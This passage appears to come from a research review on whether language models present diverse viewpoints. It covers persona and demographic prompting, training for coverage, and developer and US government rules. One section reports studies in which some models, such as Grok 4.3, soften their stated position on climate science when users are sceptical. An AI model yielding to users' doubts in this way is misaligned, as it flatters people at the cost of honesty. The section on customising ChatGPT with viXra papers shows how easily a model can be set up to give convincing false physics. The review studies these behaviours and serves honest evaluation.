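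That comparison makes the convergence look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and many words. They took responses from 43 of the original models and examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some convergence remains, but much of the similarity arises because the models are answering the same request.

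The study's main example also needs correcting, because models asked for a metaphor about time converged on one image rather than two. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the original responses they examined compared time to a river. Only 3 per cent used the study's other image, weaving, which was one of many rare ideas. People might converge on the river too, since the comparison dates from antiquity, but neither study has human data to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

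More than half of the user requests in the larger collection were for creative writing, so the study provides little evidence about social questions. Gürdal and Torul provide better evidence because they compare models with people. They found that models agree with one another more than economists do, though partly because the models use a narrower range of the voting options.

Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on text written by other models as possible causes, but leave the question open. OLMo 3 is an example of the second. Its American developer trained the Think version on answers from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and some of the Instruct version's examples came from OpenAI's models. Models could also converge without learning from each other's answers if their training text is similar. The three text collections that Ceron and colleagues examined contained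 similar political positions despite having little text in common. None of these studies trained copies of one base model on answers from different teachers and compared their views on contested questions, which would help separate the two explanations.

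## Can a model be made to present more viewpoints, and when should it?

Models can often produce views that their default answers leave out, and users and developers have several ways to elicit them. Wu and Bodhwani group these methods by whether they change the prompt, the training, or the way several outputs are combined into one answer. The methods differ a good deal in cost and effect, and listing more views does not always improve an answer.

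### Changing the prompt

The simplest method is to ask the model for more viewpoints. Yao tested this with seven chat models and 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model extracted the opinions from the answers, and Yao measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning. Instructing the models to consider diverse perspectives and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 each made almost no difference to this distance.

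Assigning the model a different occupation for each answer, in a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher", widened the spread about 2.5 times as much as assigning a personality, the best of the simple alternatives. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably widen the spread further, and in three models it narrowed it. Even with a 150-word life story for each persona, opinions were only 13.6 per cent further apart than with no persona, although they fell into 46 per cent more distinct categories.

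Yao did not compare the opinions with those of real people, and acknowledges that implausible or irrelevant views could score well on the measures. The measures also suit disciplinary viewpoints poorly because the extraction step discards factual statements, which include much of each field's evidence.

Asking a model for several perspectives can still make a single answer cover more views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, scored answers on how well they covered a list of views about everyday moral situations. Asking for several perspectives raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 21.0 to 27.3 out of 100. This is compatible with Yao's result, because Yao measured the spread of opinions across many answers, while Fu and colleagues measured how well one answer covered a fixed list.

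### Whom demographic prompts help

A prompt can also tell a model to answer as a member of a particular group, but the answer may change without coming any closer to what the group thinks. In September 2026, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models. The models rated how polite, intimate or offensive 7,210 texts were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. They used OpinionQA's score, on which 1 is a perfect match, and calculated the effect of naming a group:

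change = (score with the group's profile in the prompt) − (score with no profile)

A negative number means that the model moved away from the people it was supposed to represent.

Without a profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 post-trained models, it improved the match for five, left two unchanged and worsened it for five. The average effect on post-trained models was close to zero, but the match improved for White people and men and worsened for Black people, Asian people and women. The losses were largest for offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. The match also worsened for people with graduate degrees, so the split was not simply between majorities and minorities.

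The table shows how each group's actual offensiveness ratings differed from the average and how much the group's profile changed the post-trained models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from the average rater | Change when the prompt named the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
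| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and showed one for women that doesn't exist. The match for Black raters probably got worse because the post-trained models' ratings were already too high, so the profile moved them further from everyone's ratings. Exaggeration alone doesn't explain the worse match. If a model had started at the average rating, the profile would have moved it closer to Black raters, from 0.052 too low to 0.028 too high. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became.

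Without profiles, the models rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people. Adding profiles tended to raise the ratings, which improved the match, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group actually differed. A profile can therefore improve the match by correcting the models' general error, without capturing the group's view. The result for women shows why Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing prompts on questions where groups barely differ.

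Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's opinion of one text may come from one or two people. Averages over thousands of texts are more reliable. None of the profiles named an occupation, so the study does not show whether a model told to "answer as a sociologist" would exaggerate in the same way.

### Combining several answers or models

A developer can also collect several answers and merge them, instead of making one answer broader. Yao tried two ways to collect them. In one, each persona answered a question and then two neutral follow-ups, such as a request for other thoughts on the topic. In the other, five personas held a three-round discussion. Both produced a wider spread of opinion than single answers did.

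Personas added much less variety in discussions, however. Compared with using no personas, life stories increased the number of distinct opinion categories by 82 per cent with follow-up questions but by only 15 per cent in discussions. The simulated speakers read one another's contributions and converged, much as the simulated teams did in the Taiwan Strait wargame. Telling the speakers to disagree did not increase the range of opinions.

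Yao advises running both versions and merging the results, because 79 per cent of the opinion categories in one had no close match in the other. Two random halves of a single set of answers written without personas differed by only about 30 per cent. But when Yao split 20 personas into four groups within the same set-up, 59 to 82 per cent of one group's categories were missing from another's. Much of the apparent benefit of combining methods may therefore come from sampling more opinions from a very wide range.

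A developer can also combine different models. In Modular Pluralism, several small models, each trained on text from a different community, write drafts that a larger model merges. The eight models tested on OvertonBench covered many more viewpoints together than any one did alone. But a combined system will still miss any viewpoint that all of its models leave out.

The developer must also decide how much each component counts. For a question with fixed options, the combined share of an answer is

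combined share = w₁ × (share in model 1) + w₂ × (share in model 2) + …

where the weights w add up to one. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to an economist, a sociologist, a psychologist and a military analyst. Replacing the economist with a labour economist and a development economist would raise the weight of economics from 25 to 40 per cent, although no expert had changed their mind. Equal weights look neutral, but they depend on how someone divided the fields.

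### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues tried to train models to present several viewpoints without being asked. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 situations with views that a language model had written and people had reviewed. The researchers removed repeated views and made sure each situation had at least five distinct ones. They first trained small models on example answers that listed several perspectives and then summarised them. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model wrote a group of answers to each question and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

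The reward had three parts:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage here is measured against the reference views. Uniqueness is the share of the perspectives an answer lists that remain after merging near-duplicates. Format is worth up to 0.2, and an answer that repeats itself loses 0.2. The researchers scored coverage and uniqueness in steps, which the example below ignores.

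To calculate coverage, a program measures how similar each perspective in the answer is to each reference view. It accepts a pair only if the two are each other's best match and similar enough, then removes both from further matching. This prevents one vague sentence from counting for several views and three versions of the same argument from counting three times.

Suppose the reference list has five views about armed groups, and an answer gives five distinct views, three of which match the list. The answer earns 0.9 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format, or 1.4 in total. If it adds a paraphrase of one of its views, uniqueness falls to 0.25 and format to zero, for a total of 1.15. If it instead adds a distinct view that nobody holds, such as "they join because they like the uniforms", the total stays at 1.4. The reward encourages coverage and discourages repetition, but it doesn't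 penalize invented views, so it doesn't train for validity.

The table shows results on a version of OvertonBench and on Fu and colleagues' own test, in which a program estimated how strongly an answer implied the reference views.

| Model | Own test, plain question (out of 100) | Own test, asked for several views | Own test, after training | OvertonBench, asked for several views (0 to 1) | OvertonBench, after training |
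|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | – | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Modular Pluralism scored 39.2 on the first test and 0.389 on the second. All four trained models improved on both tests, so the training seems to increase coverage, but the size of the gain is much less certain. On the researchers' own test, even the smallest trained model beat GPT-5.4. However, the views in that test came from the same machine-written collection as the training data, so the models may partly have learned that collection's style. On OvertonBench, the gains were much smaller and GPT-5.4 stayed ahead. The ratings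 there also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of people, and in the original study, predictions by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked models poorly.

Fu and colleagues tested the protection against repetition by removing parts of it from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without one-to-one matching, the model's score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4. Without the uniqueness reward, the score hardly changed, but the share of distinct perspectives fell from 97.7 to 91.4 per cent and the answers kept getting longer as training continued. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage hurt the score more than removing the uniqueness reward did, lowering it to 43.7.

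### Two prompts about armed groups

Most users cannot retrain a model, but they can choose what to ask for. The two answers below are invented illustrations, not the output of any model. The first is the kind of answer that might follow a request for a balanced explanation of why young men join armed groups:

> Young men join armed groups for many reasons, including poverty, injustice and a desire to belong. Some experts stress economic causes, while others point to politics or identity. Most agree that jobs, better government and security all matter.

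The second might follow a request to explain the question as an economist, a sociologist, a psychologist and a military analyst would, with evidence and a remedy from each:

> An economist would ask what a recruit gives up by joining. Violence rose in Colombia's coffee regions when coffee prices and wages fell, which suggests that paid work could reduce violence, although in Iraq and Afghanistan, places with more unemployment tended to have less violence. A sociologist would ask who holds power. States that exclude large ethnic groups face more rebellion, and a job programme would not end that exclusion. A psychologist would ask what the group offers someone who feels he does not matter, and how else he could earn respect. A military analyst would ask whether the state controls the area and how the rebels get people and weapons, because grievances are also common in places with no insurgency.

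The balanced answer mentions causes from several fields, so a program that matches claims might score it well for coverage. But it contains no evidence, and its last sentence hides the disagreement over whether providing jobs would work. The other answer would let a reader see why a job programme might fail and look up the findings.

Naming disciplines has drawbacks too. None of the four speakers mentions coercion, although many former Tamil Tigers did. Each field gets one voice, even though its researchers disagree, and roughly equal space, however strong or weak its evidence. A user could ask what the four accounts leave out and where researchers within each field disagree. Nobody appears to have compared these two kinds of prompt on this question, and naming disciplines works only for someone who already knows which ones to name.

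### The case for breadth and the case against

One reason to offer several views is that the user should decide between them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that AI should help people see more wisely "by their own lights", and that this matters more as people do more of their thinking with the help of AI. Someone who sees only the economic explanation of armed groups cannot decide whether political exclusion matters more, and may not realise that there are other explanations.

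Presenting more viewpoints can also limit the damage from shared mistakes. Suppose five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five rely on the same source, the majority will be right only 70 per cent of the time. Language models resemble the second group more than human experts do, since their answers agree so often. Including serious alternatives in an answer gives readers a chance to notice an error that every model makes, provided the alternatives come with enough evidence to judge them.

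Critics object that presenting many viewpoints can create false balance. A reader who sees five explanations of equal length may reasonably assume that they have similar support. An answer can also be too broad to use. If an aid worker has money for one project and asks which would keep most young men out of a militia, a list of seven causes doesn't help her choose. A good adviser would recommend a project and say what would change the advice, for instance that protection should come before jobs if the militia is taking recruits by force.

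That kind of answer partly addresses both concerns, because it gives a definite view and also presents the alternatives. Someone still has to decide which alternatives deserve to be included.

### Do models give way to people who doubt the science?

If models tended to present two sides of everything, a sceptical user might easily lead them to treat settled science as a debate. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models generated 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The questions stayed the same while the user's tone varied between neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical.

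A judge model detected almost no false balance at any level of doubt. Cheon then measured how often the answers used phrases that assert the scientific consensus. On climate change, Llama used such phrases almost three times as often with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen used them somewhat more often, and Mistral barely changed. More of these phrases do not guarantee a better explanation, but another judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the one written for the sceptic more assertive 63.6 per cent of the time.

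However, Llama rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. In five-turn conversations about climate change in which the user grew more sceptical, Llama stated facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly, though this test used few questions. Mistral's answers may have stayed steady only because the user's scepticism hardly affected the model. A simple classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user was sceptical every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72 per cent of the time for Mistral.

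Not all larger models stay firm. In Timoneda's conversations about climate change, Grok 4.3 softened its position with strong sceptics, while most of the other systems barely moved. These results give little support to the fear that models generally retreat from settled science, but a user cannot assume that a particular model will hold its position through a long conversation.

### When more viewpoints make an answer worse

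*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowing what not to read is an important part of expertise. Physicists learn from colleagues which papers to ignore, but a language model has no such experience. The paper argues that models usually get physics right because mainstream work dominates the text available online.

To show how fragile this is, they took 20 papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative science. Ten were on the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) and ten on gravitational waves. They gave each set to a customised version of ChatGPT 5.1 and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, without citing them or comparing them with mainstream work. Two physicists marked the answers to 11 questions. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 out of 10 on every question.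 The customised version for gravitational waves never scored above 2. Its answers were fluent, and the non-physicists on the team could not tell that they were wrong.

The models were following instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about their default answers. But it shows that someone can produce a convincing source of bad science with little work. Collins and colleagues needed about ten hours to select each set of papers and a few more to set up the model, and they did no training.

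High coverage does not guarantee a good answer. When the researchers asked whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant, the customised model listed ten explanations, including sphere packing, knots in spacetime, chaos theory and the golden ratio. Somebody holds each of these views, so the answer would score very well on coverage and validity against a reference list drawn from viXra. Both physicists gave it 1 out of 10 and wanted a short answer saying that nobody knows yet.

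Mainstream opinion is less uniform on most social questions than in physics, so it gives a model less protection from weak work and an expert less reason to ignore dissent. How many viewpoints an answer should include depends on what is in dispute. If the dispute is about facts, a model should report what the data show and their limits. If it is about which causes matter most, the model should include the serious explanations and say how strong the evidence is for each. If it is about values, the model has the least reason to rank the positions for the user.

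### What developers and the US government require

Anthropic's published rules make a similar distinction. Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay accurate on politically sensitive topics. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited political opinions. Companies that build products on Claude may change these defaults within limits.

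Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Anthropic says Claude should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Anthropic therefore asks for Overton pluralism on open questions and steerable pluralism on request, but not distributional pluralism.

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, of which honesty and human agency are the most relevant here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

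These values leave room for either a broad answer or a direct one. The February 2025 version was more specific. Mowshowitz lists its rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, including assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The objectivity rule was to give each view attention in proportion to its credible support, which directly addresses the problem of false balance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to an earlier version in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples are too easy to show what a model should do in hard cases.

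In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or conflicting. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

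The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and calling it a dogma is itself a position on a contested question. Anthropic's rules and the order both concern fairness between political sides, and neither mentions academic disciplines. An account of armed groups that used only economics could meet both of the order's principles if it was truthful, stated its uncertainties and favoured no party. Anthropic's rule on multiple perspectives is stricter, but a model could try to satisfy it by presenting the views of a left-wing economist and a right-wing one.
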